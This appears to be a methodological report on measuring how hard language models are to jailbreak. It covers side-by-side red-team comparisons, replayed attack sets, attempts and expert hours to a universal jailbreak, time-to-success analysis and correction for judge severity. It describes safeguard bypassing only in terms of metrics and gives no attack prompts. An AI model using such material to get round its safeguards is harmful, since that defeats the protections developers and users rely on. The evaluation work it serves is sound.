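For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. These testers tried to get help with planning violent attacks from gpt-5-thinking and the older o3, with the two models again shown side by side and anonymously. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. It would take about 4,500 independent ratings to give an interval that narrow, but only 25 people did the rating. If the rates at which individual testers preferred gpt-5-thinking had a standard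 deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin for a wider population of such experts would be at least 4 points either way, rather than 1.4. Even then, gpt-5-thinking would be clearly ahead.

A bigger limitation is that these percentages don't measure how often a model fails. For o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI counted only conversations in which a tester saw at least one unsafe answer. Suppose one model is unsafe in 20 of 1,000 conversations and another in 10, never in the same conversation. The second model is then safer in 67% of the 30 conversations that count. If the numbers were 600 and 300, the result would still be 67%, although both models would be unsafe 30 times as often.

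Attack success rates and side-by-side comparisons can rank models differently. OpenAI also opened these models to attack on the Gray Swan Arena, a public testing platform. There, 6% of submissions seeking harmful text succeeded against o1, compared with about 3.5% against GPT-4o, although testers had found o1 safer side by side. OpenAI attributes this to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals. In the later round, the average success rate was 3.6% against o3-mini, 4.0% against GPT-4o and 1.9% against o1. So o3-mini looked about as weak as GPT-4o on the platform and about as strong as o1 side by side. The topics and judges differed, and the mix of attackers may have differed too, so the two results could both be right, but neither measure can replace the other.

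Raters' judgments also depend on things other than danger. OpenAI found that some testers preferred GPT-4o because it explained its refusals more fully than o1 did. In a long conversation, a follow-up message that suits one model's last answer may make little sense as a reply to the other's. A tester who concentrates on the more forthcoming model will then test the other less rigorously. Evaluators can check for this by comparing results from first messages with results from whole conversations.

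### Replaying the same attacks

Replay removes the tester from the comparison. The evaluator collects a fixed set of attacks, written by people or programs, and runs all of them on every model, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard. Replay is cheap, avoids the effects of testers learning or tiring between models, and still works years later on new models.

The results of replaying attacks depend heavily on which model the attacks were found on. Suppose models A and B are equally weak, and testers look for attacks on A and keep only those that succeed. Every attack in the set has worked on A at least once, but perhaps only half of them will work on B. Replaying the set on both models would make A look much weaker, simply because the testers searched for attacks on A.

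The OpenAI study of o1-preview reduced this problem by collecting 20 successful attacks at each of the five settings, then trying each one on the other four. It therefore has results both for fresh attacks and for replayed ones:

| Computing before answering | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per successful fresh attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of 80 replayed attacks | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

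The first setting is the weakest on both measures. The fifth looks tougher than the third and fourth against fresh attacks, but hardly different against replayed ones. That might be because testers, unlike a fixed set of attacks, can adapt to a model, or it might be chance. Each average is based on only 20 successes, so the standard error is about 5 for the average of 22.6 attempts and about 3 for the average of 15.6, before accounting for differences between testers.

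The replayed sets also differed slightly, because the first setting was tested on attacks that had beaten the fifth, and the fifth on attacks that had beaten the first. If it takes a better attack to beat a tougher setting, the first setting had the harder test, and the gap between 36% and 19% somewhat overstates the difference between the two settings.

Replay also becomes less useful for telling models apart as they improve. In OpenAI's tests on a set of attacks by human red teamers, GPT-4o scored 0.97, o1-mini 0.95 and o3-mini 0.97, where 1 is a perfect score. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored the same, although the side-by-side testers had found a large difference between them. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the scores on human-sourced attacks were 1 for o3, 0.99 for o4-mini and 0.97 for o1, which leaves almost no room for a later model to do better.

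Harder attack sets can still separate current models. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attacks seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating this gap as a measure of relative strength would require knowing how many of the attacks originally succeeded against Sol or its predecessors. Developers also fix the weaknesses they know about, so a new model may resist old attacks without being much harder to break with new ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company replayed earlier attacks on Astra to check that they no longer worked and ran new rounds of automated attacks. The new rounds are better evidence of what an adaptive attacker could do.

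An evaluator comparing models by replaying attacks should collect the same number of attacks from each model and report the results separately for each source model. If attacks found on A work on B 50% of the time, and attacks found on B work on A 20% of the time, then B is probably the weaker model, provided that the same testers spent equal effort on both. People still need to do some fresh testing to find what the fixed set misses.

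### Linking separate campaigns

Often no single evaluation includes both models, because one came out a year after the other. Results from two campaigns with different testers can still be compared if something links the campaigns.

One way to compare models tested by different teams is to have both teams also attack a reference model. Suppose one team succeeds 40% of the time against A and 30% against the reference, while a later team succeeds 32% of the time against B and 15% against the reference. The success rate against A is 8 points higher than against B, but the second team did only half as well against the reference, which suggests that it was less skilled. On the log-odds scale, A is weaker than the reference by 0.44 and B is weaker than it by 0.98. The estimated difference is 0.54, so an attacker's odds of success would be about 1.7 times as high against B as against A.

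The link makes the estimate less precise, because it now combines four success rates instead of two. With the variances from the earlier example, two crossed campaigns of 400 attempts each would give a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for a single campaign that included both models. The link also fails if the reference model changes, so the evaluator needs a frozen version, along with the same tasks and the same standard for success. Even a frozen model can become easier to attack as methods that work on it spread online. The later team will then look more skilled than it is, and the new model will look more resistant to attack than it is.

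Testers who take part in both campaigns can also link them. If five testers do so and make 20 attempts in each, the difference between their results also has a standard error of 0.069, as long as their skill has not changed. Months of practice have probably changed it, though. Using both links lets the evaluator check one against the other. If the returning testers do better against the reference model than they did before, either they have improved or the model has become better known, and the evaluator should not attribute the change to the new model.

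OpenAI's side-by-side tests contain a link of this kind, because o1 and GPT-4o appeared in two campaigns. Testers preferred o1 about 68% of the time in the first, excluding ties, and 71.8% in the second. The agreement is reassuring, although conditions differed because the models in the second campaign could browse the web and run code.

### Keeping the instructions the same

All of these designs assume that testers receive the same instructions for every model. The best evidence that this matters comes from the November 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used manual testing and 190 were automated. For their experiment, they took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers and rewrote each set to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks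 from each version and ran them on five models. Of the 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium-length ones and 19.2% with long ones. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. If one model's testers had received long instructions and another's medium-length ones, two equally safe models could have differed by about 4 percentage points in attack success. As with the effect of examples, other features of the instructions could explain part of these differences.

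The researchers did control how specifically the instructions described the harm, and the effect depended on the model. When the instructions named physical harm in general, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time. When they named a particular kind of physical harm, the rate fell to 5.1%. Across all five models, the same change lowered the rate only from 14.6% to 13.1%. So the gap between GLM-5.2 and the other models depends on how the instructions describe the harm, even when the instructions are the same for every model.

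The study did not test people, who may skim their instructions, ask the organisers to explain them or fall back on habits from earlier exercises. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. Until someone does that research, a cautious evaluator would fix the wording of the instructions before testing starts and, if it has to change, retest every model with the new version. An evaluator with enough testers can also write two versions, give each to a random half of the testers and have both halves attack every model. If the models' ranking changes with the version, it depends on the instructions as well as the models.

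## Counting attempts, time and persistence

Testers who receive the same instructions and attack the same models may still put in very different amounts of work. Someone who sends 500 messages will usually look more skilled than an equally able person who sends five. Uneven effort can also distort comparisons between models. If testers give up on model A after five messages and attack model B all week, B will look weaker even if the two are equally easy to break.

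These differences can be large, as logs from Crucible show. Crucible is a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to get past the defences of AI applications in capture-the-flag challenges, much like the players in the Hack The Box contest. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of activity on 30 challenges, during which 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts.

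### What counts as an attempt

On Crucible, an attempt is a single query to a challenge. The same logs give very different success rates for queries, for users, and for pairs of a user and a challenge that the user tried:

| Unit | Number | Number with a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 214,271 | 4,214 | 1.97% |
| User-challenge pair | 6,627 | 3,233 | 48.79% |
| User | 1,674 | about 986 | 58.9% |

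Other evaluations use other units. The participatory study with 82 attempts counted whole conversations, while OpenAI's Gray Swan figures are based on submissions. If a tester sends 20 messages in one conversation and only the last one works, the success rate is 5% per message and 100% per conversation. A model that often fails late in long conversations will look much safer when evaluators count messages. Evaluators should choose the unit before testing starts and log every message, so that others can recalculate the rate with a different unit.

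The success rate per query also depends heavily on a few people and tasks. One Crucible user made 37,698 attempts, or 18% of the total, while the median user made 18. One of the 30 challenges, brig1, received 55,201 attempts, of which only 0.03% worked. Excluding it would raise the overall success rate from 1.97% to about 2.6%.

By contrast, repeated successes raise the success rate. Crucible recorded 4,214 successful queries but only 3,233 solved user-challenge pairs, so 981 successes (23%) came from users who had already solved that challenge. A tester who finds a working attack on the tenth try and stops has a success rate of 10%. If the same tester sends that attack ten more times and it always works, the rate rises to 55% (11 of 20).

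Duplicate messages are still informative because a language model can respond differently each time. They show how reliably an attack works, but not how easily a tester can find one. An evaluator who wants to know both should count first successes separately from repeats and mark identical or nearly identical messages in the log.

### From one attempt to fifty

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Against a model that resists 98% of attempts, about 64% of people who try 50 times will therefore succeed at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64).

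The formula fails when testers differ in skill, even if their average chance is still 2%:

| Testers | Average chance per attempt | Share who succeed within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 2% chance | 2% | 64% |
| Half have 3.5% and half have 0.5% | 2% | 53% |
| One in five has 10% and the rest have 0% | 2% | 20% |

Extra attempts add little for a strong tester, who has probably succeeded already, and nothing for a tester who has no chance. Differences between tasks have the same effect, so an evaluator who extrapolates from the average success rate per attempt will usually overstate what 50 attempts can achieve.

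That rule assumes that everyone makes the same number of attempts, but Crucible's users did not. They averaged 32 attempts per pair. With a 1.97% chance of success on each, the formula predicts that they would solve 47% of pairs. This is close to the actual 48.79% only because the 1.97% rate includes repeated successes on the same pair. Counting one success per solved pair lowers the rate to 1.5% and the prediction to 39%. That prediction is too low because users solved easy challenges in a few attempts and made thousands of attempts on hard ones, so the pooled rate mostly reflects the hard challenges.

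### Stopping, giving up and getting paid

Stopping after a success can change the attack success rate even if nobody's skill changes. If the testers in the middle row of the table all make 50 attempts regardless of outcome, 2% of the attempts will succeed on average. If they stop at their first success, the rate falls to about 1.5%, because the better testers leave early and the weaker ones make most of the attempts. An evaluator who lets testers continue against one model but stops them after a success against another will therefore get different success rates for two equally weak models.

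When testers give up, the share who ever succeed falls, but the success rate per attempt hardly changes if all the testers are equally skilled.

How testers are paid affects all of these decisions. A flat fee for each success encourages them to choose the easiest model and submit the same attack repeatedly. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but also much of the reason to persist with a hard task.

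OpenAI tried a more careful arrangement in *IH-Challenge* (2026), a study of training models to follow a developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them. It hired 127 remote workers and asked each to attack ten combinations of a system and a type of task. Each combination had a bounty of $30 per assigned worker, split among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers, so a lone winner would get $510, but each would get only $30 if all 17 succeeded. This rewarded workers for persisting with hard tasks and discouraged them from sharing their methods, since sharing would have made individual testers look more able than they were.

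| System | Average attempts per task | Success rate per task | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Retrained model | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Retrained model with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

OpenAI interprets the rise from 33 to 52 attempts as a sign that testers worked harder on the retrained model. Part of the rise could come from testers stopping once they succeeded, which happened more often with the original model. But early stopping probably doesn't explain all of it. If every tester had the same limit on attempts and a constant chance of success, early stopping would only account for a rise from about 45 to 52. Testers therefore seem to have persisted longer with the retrained model, yet they still succeeded less often. With equal effort, the gap between the success rates of 36.2% and 11.7% would probably have been wider.

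The three rows cover 804 tasks, but 127 workers with ten assignments each would have had 1,270. If workers abandoned many of the other 466, the success rates apply only to the tasks they persisted with.

### Did automation make Crucible's users more successful?

Mulla and colleagues' main finding is that automated approaches solved 69.5% of user-challenge pairs, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. They conclude that automation significantly outperforms manual testing. Only 347 pairs (5.2%) involved automation, which the paper's abstract mistakenly describes as 5.2% of users.

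Users chose whether to automate their attacks, and those who can write a program to do this may also be more skilled or determined in other ways. The researchers inferred the method from the logs. They divided each user's activity into sessions wherever there was a gap of more than five minutes, then labeled the sessions using rules, a trained classifier and two language models.

Those labels partly reflect effort. The initial rules marked sessions with more than 1,000 queries as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, and the number of queries was also the classifier's strongest predictor. A pair counted as automated if any of its sessions was automated, so a user who kept returning to a challenge had more chances to receive that label. Of the 347 pairs, 187 were hybrids that also included manual sessions.

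A modest difference in persistence could produce the whole gap. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, 32 attempts would succeed 48% of the time and 59 attempts would succeed 70% of the time. The true difference was probably larger. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 8.0 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated session. The automated figure can't be right, because 868 sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. But if the manual figure is correct, automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, nine times the manual average.

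The paper's best evidence is its challenge-by-challenge comparison. Automated pairs had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the advantage does not come from people automating the easy ones. Standardisation confirms this. If manual users had faced the same mix of challenges as automated users, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost the same as their unadjusted rate. Purely automated pairs had the highest success rate, at 76.9%, followed by hybrid pairs at 63.1%, which was also higher than the manual rate.

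Comparing users on the same challenge removes differences in difficulty, but not in skill or persistence. On the popcorn challenge, 22 of the 26 users counted as automated, including all 11 who solved it. On deeptweak, 9 of the 16 automated users succeeded, compared with none of the 17 manual users. These results could mean automation was essential, or that the label covered almost anyone who kept trying. Without those two challenges, the standardised comparison is roughly 72% to 54%, and many of the remaining challenges had fewer than ten automated pairs.

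Some of the bias makes automation look less effective than it is. Mulla and colleagues point out that people who can solve a challenge by hand in a few minutes have no reason to write a program. Their quick successes raise the manual rate, while users who have already failed by hand may turn to automation on the tasks they find hardest. The true benefit of automation could therefore be larger or smaller than 22 points.

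Whether to adjust for the number of attempts depends on the question. Automation makes it easy to keep trying, and Mulla and colleagues see this thoroughness as one of its strengths. Someone who wants to know how often attackers with automated tools succeed should count the extra attempts as part of the benefit, but to find out whether those tools produce better attacks, they should compare equal numbers of attempts. For either purpose, the evaluators would do better to randomly assign half of the testers to use automated tools and set the same time limit for everyone.

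### Time to first success

Total counts ignore when a success happened and how long the unsuccessful testers kept trying. Time-to-event analysis uses both. Its basic quantity is the hazard, which here is the chance that a tester who has not yet succeeded will do so on the next attempt. If hₖ is the hazard at attempt k, the chance of having had no success after n attempts is

Sₙ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

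With a constant hazard of 2%, S₅₀ is 36%, so the chance of success is 64%, as before. The analysis can also use hours instead of attempts. The hazard is then a rate per hour, h(t), and the chance of no success by time t is the exponential of minus the total hazard up to t.

The hazard can change as testing continues. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of how long computer drives last, interprets a falling hazard as a sign of early defects and a rising hazard as a sign of wear. In human-driven safety evaluations, a rising hazard suggests that testers are learning about the model, and a falling hazard suggests that they are running out of ideas.

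If testers learn as they go, a model they test for a month will face better attacks than one they test for a week. Evaluators should therefore compare models at the same point in testing, for example by the share of testers who have succeeded by their 50th attempt. The drive study raises a related problem, which is that researchers cannot treat an old drive as new just because their records start late. Similarly, a tester who has practised on the model elsewhere is not a beginner at their first recorded attempt.

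When a tester gives up, the evaluator knows only that success would have taken longer than the time the tester spent. Statisticians call such a record censored. Counting it as a permanent failure makes the model look too strong, and leaving the tester out makes it look too weak.

The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates the hazard at each point from the people who are still trying. Imagine that ten people attack a model:

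| Event | Testers still trying beforehand | Estimated chance of no success so far |
|---|---|---|
| Two succeed on attempt 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Four give up after attempt 20 | 8 | 80% |
| Two succeed on attempt 40 | 4 | 80% × ½ = 40% |
| Two reach the limit of 50 attempts | 2 | 40% |

Four of the ten testers succeeded, but the method estimates that six would have succeeded within 50 attempts if nobody had given up. This assumes that those who left would have done as well as those who stayed. If they left because they were making no progress, the estimate is too high. Without any assumption about them, the number could be anywhere from four to eight, so the evaluator should ask people why they stopped.

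Differences between testers make a hazard harder to interpret. In the earlier example, half the group has a 3.5% chance of success on each attempt and half has a 0.5% chance, so the group's hazard starts at 2%. By attempt 51, most of the stronger testers have succeeded and left, and the hazard among those remaining is about 1%. No tester's chance has changed, though the decline could be mistaken for fatigue or a tougher model. Learning can hide this decline by raising the hazard at the same time.

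Statisticians call such unmeasured differences between people frailty, a term that makes more sense for patients than for attackers. The "frail" testers here are those who tend to succeed soon. A model can include a frailty for each tester alongside the effects of time and the target model:

log-odds of success on the next attempt = effect of attempt number + effect of target model + tester's frailty.

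*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same equation without the frailty term to study when AI agents end a 20-step task, and treats agents that never end it as censored. *Surviving the frailty of time to event analysis in massive datasets* (2025), which concerns medical records, shows how to estimate hundreds of thousands of individual frailties on an ordinary workstation.

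Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle in a safety evaluation. It is harder to tell whether the hazard fell because of frailty or fatigue, since one success per tester provides little evidence. To separate them, the evaluator needs to observe the same people attacking several models or tasks, as in a crossed design. A tester who succeeds quickly on most of them is probably skilled, whereas one who was quick only once may have been lucky.

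### Working time and calendar time

Time-based measures depend on which hours are counted, and that choice can affect the results more than differences between testers do. Mulla and colleagues measured a Crucible user's solve time from the first query to the successful one, including breaks. On brig1 the average was 1,923 hours, or 80 days. Someone who sent one query, returned two months later and succeeded within ten minutes would have a solve time of two months.

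*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) used such times to compare AI agents with people and reported that the agents were over 5,000 times as efficient on hard challenges. On a challenge called turtle, people took an average of 1,296.5 hours, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 8.9 minutes. Unlike the AI figure, the human figure includes sleep, work and days spent on other things. The AI figure also covers only successful runs, and Claude failed in nine of its ten runs. The agents may well be much faster, but these data can't show by how much.

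Leaving out failures distorts comparisons between people too. Among users who succeeded, the median solve time on Crucible was 1.5 minutes for manual users and 11.6 minutes for automated ones. A manual user who would have needed three hours but gave up after one is left out of these figures, while an automated user whose program succeeded after three hours is counted.

Researchers can estimate working time from activity logs. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic divided the testing period into short intervals and counted a person as active in any interval with at least one query. It chose the interval length that brought the total closest to the hours participants reported in a survey. This method leaves out long breaks but relies on participants' memories of how long they worked, which the paper acknowledges they may have overestimated. Anthropic also checked how the estimate changed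 when it removed queries sent too fast for a person to have typed.

### Violations per person per hour

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its Llama 2 language models, made an early attempt to account for testers' effort. It defined a model's robustness as the average number of prompts per person per hour that drew a response breaking Meta's rules, so a lower number means a more robust model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

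Dividing by hours prevents a larger team or a longer session from making a model look weaker. But the measure still combines two things:

violations per hour = prompts per hour × chance that a prompt succeeds.

At 18 prompts an hour and a 10% success rate, testers would find 1.8 violations an hour. At 9 prompts an hour and 5%, they would find 0.45. Violations per hour would fall to a quarter, although the success rate per prompt only halved. The pace might have slowed because a stronger model required more elaborate attacks, because testers were tired, or because a new group had taken over. A tester who finds one working prompt and writes many small variations can also raise the count without finding a new weakness.

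Employees, contract workers and outside companies tested Meta's model in rounds over several months. If the testers improved in that time, the fourfold fall understates the model's progress. If later groups were less skilled, or if testers kept using ideas that Meta had already trained the model to resist, the fall overstates how much harder the model had become for a new attacker to break.

Meta could have separated these explanations by having each round's testers also attack the original model. If the last group had found 2.7 violations an hour on the original and 0.45 on the latest version, the model would have improved sixfold against those testers. They would also have been 1.5 times as productive as the first group, which found 1.8 an hour on the original. Without that comparison, the fall from 1.8 to 0.45 does not show how much of the change came from the model.

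### Expert hours to a general bypass

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time for the older system and more than 7 hours for the newer one. The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

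This measure is useful because it sets a demanding standard for success and a tester cannot improve the result by submitting the same attack twice. It also approximates how much work a capable attacker would have to do, which is what a developer wants to know.

However, the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert testing the older system found and applied an already public attack, while the experts testing the newer one had to develop their own. The 10-minute figure therefore depends on what others had published, and the same safeguard might have taken hours to break before that attack became known.

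Two search times are also too few to estimate a ratio reliably. If each figure comes from one search and the hazard is constant, luck alone can easily make one search many times longer than another. The 95% interval for the ratio of the average search times would then run from about 1.1 to 1,600. The newer system was probably harder to break, but the data don't support a figure as precise as "40-fold".

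Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, is similarly cautious. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, he called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said that the team was working on better ones. He also reported that the team needed about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break its safeguards on other kinds of harm. Because the model was the same, this difference is harder to attribute to changes in the testers and is good evidence that developers had protected some areas much better than others.

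Comparisons over time are harder because, as Davies noted, attackers become more sophisticated whenever defenders make progress. If the institute's experts had become twice as fast between the two tests, the newer system would have taken them about 14 hours at their earlier speed instead of 7, so the reported time would understate how much the safeguards had improved against an attacker of fixed skill. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. Safeguards may still have improved since the seven-hour result, as the attackers had more experience and the harmful requests were different.

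Expert hours also can't predict how long a novice would need. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, but the ratio of novice to expert time may differ between systems, because a novice can copy a published attack but may never develop a new one.

More testers and more detailed records would make the measure more useful. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting, for each tester, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against time spent. The curves would show whether one discovery was enough for every request or each needed new work, and whether a short average time was due to one exceptional tester. They would have testers continue past the point where the system would have banned their account, and evaluators add the estimated time needed to get around the ban. Several experts would have to work independently on each system, and evaluators would have to record the hours spent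 by those who failed. For comparisons across years, some of the experts should also attack an older system that has been kept unchanged, with the evaluators forbidding bypasses already known to work on it.

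## Agreeing on what counts as a success

Counts of attempts and hours both depend on a judgment of when an attempt has succeeded. The judge may be the tester, another person or a program. Outright refusals and complete sets of dangerous instructions are easy to judge, but many responses fall in between. An answer can sound harmful but be too vague to use, or look detailed but be wrong. Judges can mistakenly count these in-between responses as successes or as failures.

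A judge's mistakes matter less when they are equally common on every model. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe responses, whichever model wrote them. A true gap of 10 percentage points between two models will shrink to 8.5, but the weaker model will still look weaker. The ranking can be wrong when error rates differ between models, for example when a lenient judge grades one model and a strict judge grades the other. A single judge's error rates can also differ between models, for example if one model explains its refusals at such length that the judge mistakes them for help.

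### A false gap of eight points

In this invented example, testers make 1,000 attempts against each of two models. Both models truly fail on 20% of attempts, and the judges catch 90% of those failures. But the judges also count 5% of model A's safe responses as failures, and 15% of model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 200 | 200 |
| Real failures that the judges catch | 180 | 180 |
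| Safe responses | 800 | 800 |
| False alarms | 40 | 120 |
| Observed success rate | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

Model B looks clearly weaker, although the two models are equally weak. The 8-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so it would pass an ordinary significance test. Having every tester attack both models would not remove the gap, because the testers did not cause it.

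False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a model truly fails in 1% of attempts, judges with the error rates for model A will report a failure rate of 5.9%, and only about 15% of the failures they count will be real.

### Correcting the rate

The observed rate is the sum of the failures caught and the false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

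Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

It recovers the right answer for both models:

- Model A: (0.22 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20
- Model B: (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20

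To estimate the two error rates, the evaluator needs gold-standard labels, which are verdicts reliable enough to treat as true. A panel of subject experts might produce them by checking whether a response's instructions would work, without knowing which model wrote the response or what the ordinary judge decided. The labelled set needs real failures to estimate the catch rate and safe responses to estimate the false-alarm rate.

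It must also cover each model separately, and each judge if different judges graded different models. If the evaluator applied the average false-alarm rate of 10% to both models in the example, the corrected rates would be 15% for A and 25% for B, a wider gap than before the correction.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the experts label a separate set of 200 attempts on each model, and 40 in each set are real failures. The corrected gap between the models is zero, but its margin of error is about 9 points, compared with 4 for the misleading uncorrected gap.

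The estimate is more precise if the experts can label a random sample of the evaluation's own attempts. On model B, they would find real failures in about 60% of the responses the judges flagged and about 2.9% of those the judges passed. The judges flagged 30% of responses and passed 70%, so the estimated failure rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.029 ≈ 0.20. With 200 labels per model, the margin of error on the gap falls to about 6 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction is still useful when the labels come from an earlier evaluation, if the judges' error rates have not changed since.

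### Testers who grade themselves

When testers judge their own attempts, a lenient tester looks like a skilled one. If one tester reports success in 30% of attempts and another in 15%, the first may be twice as effective or may count half-answers as successes. Paying testers for each success gives them a reason to be lenient. Much of this leniency cancels out of model comparisons, as general skill does, when every tester attacks every model (a crossed design), but not when each model has different testers (a nested design).

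Anthropic relied on self-grading in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Its 324 testers made 38,961 attacks on 12 versions of a language model and rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. They assigned testers to models at random and did not reveal which model was which, so lenient testers were no more likely to get one model than another. But about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results depended heavily on a few people's standards.

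The researchers also had a program score the transcripts for harmlessness, but it was not an independent check because they had trained it on the testers' choices between pairs of responses. One type of system in the comparison also used such a program to pick the 2 least harmful of 16 possible responses before the tester saw them. Its good harmlessness scores are therefore partly a result of that selection.

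In a follow-up experiment, three reviewers rated each of 1,000 transcripts. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares the agreement among several judges with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is how often two ratings of the same transcript match. Chance agreement is how often they would match if the judges gave ratings at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

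Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Some of that rise occurs because Fleiss's kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. Leaving out the testers' own ratings raised kappa further, to 0.55. If half of the yes-or-no ratings were "yes", a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two reviewers disagreed on more than one transcript in five.

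The rise from 0.49 to 0.55 suggests that testers judged somewhat differently from people who only read the transcripts, but it doesn't show whether the testers were more generous or stricter.

### Why agreement does not reveal severity

Judge severity is how reluctant a judge is to call an attempt successful, compared with other judges. Agreement measures don't capture it because they count disagreements without recording which judge was stricter. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 transcripts. They agree that 20 attempts broke the model and 64 did not, and they disagree on the other 16.

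| How the 16 disagreements split | First judge's success rate | Second judge's success rate | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 each way | 28% | 28% | 0.60 |
| The first judge says "success" in all 16 | 36% | 20% | 0.60 |

In the second row, an evaluator who gave one model to each judge would find a 16-point gap between equally weak models. The evaluator could not detect this problem from kappa.

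Even when judges agree perfectly, their grades can show a false difference between models. If two strict judges grade model A and two lenient judges grade model B, each pair may agree on every transcript, but the models' success rates will still differ because the pairs apply different standards.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. Suppose two judges each catch 90% of failures, raise false alarms on 5% of safe responses and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.72 when half of the responses are real failures but only 0.23 when 2% are, even though the judges are just as accurate and their raw agreement rises from 86% to 90%. The same judges can therefore look less reliable when they grade a safer model. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a survey of agreement measures in language research, lists this kind of label imbalance among the factors to consider when choosing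 a measure.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testers have long had to compare essays marked by different examiners. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which belongs to the same family as the item response models that can estimate testers' skill. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to human ratings of AI output. For a response that gets one of two neighbouring ratings, k or k − 1, it gives the log-odds of the higher one:

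ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Applied to safety judging, the terms are:

- θ, the harmfulness of the response itself
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion, since a response may count as "harmful" more easily than as "detailed enough to follow"
- ρ, the judge's severity
- τₖ, the extra difficulty of the step from rating k − 1 to rating k.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let τₖ differ between judges, which lets them identify judges who avoid the ends of the scale. A yes-or-no verdict has only one step. If θ is 1 and both δ and τ are 0, a judge with a severity of −0.5 will call the response a success 82% of the time, and a judge with a severity of 1 will do so 50% of the time. A more severe judge therefore credits the tester with fewer successes, which makes the model look safer.

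The model can separate severity from harmfulness only if judges share some transcripts. Suppose one judge was more severe in 12 of the 16 disagreements in the earlier example, and the other in 4. Both judges read the same responses, so θ, δ and τ cancel, and the ratio of 12 to 4 depends only on the judges. The estimated difference in severity is ln(12/4), or about 1.1, with a standard error of √(1/12 + 1/4) ≈ 0.58. The 95% interval therefore runs from about zero to 2.2. Four times as many shared transcripts would halve the standard error.

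If one group of judges sees only model A and another sees only model B, no amount of data can separate the judges' severity from the harmfulness of the models' responses. Adding 1 to the severity of every judge of B and 1 to the harmfulness of every response from B leaves all the predictions unchanged. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five ratings per response as an example of enough repetition, but warn that judges must also overlap in what they rate. The evaluator can still compare two judges who share no transcripts, though less precisely, if both overlap with a third judge.

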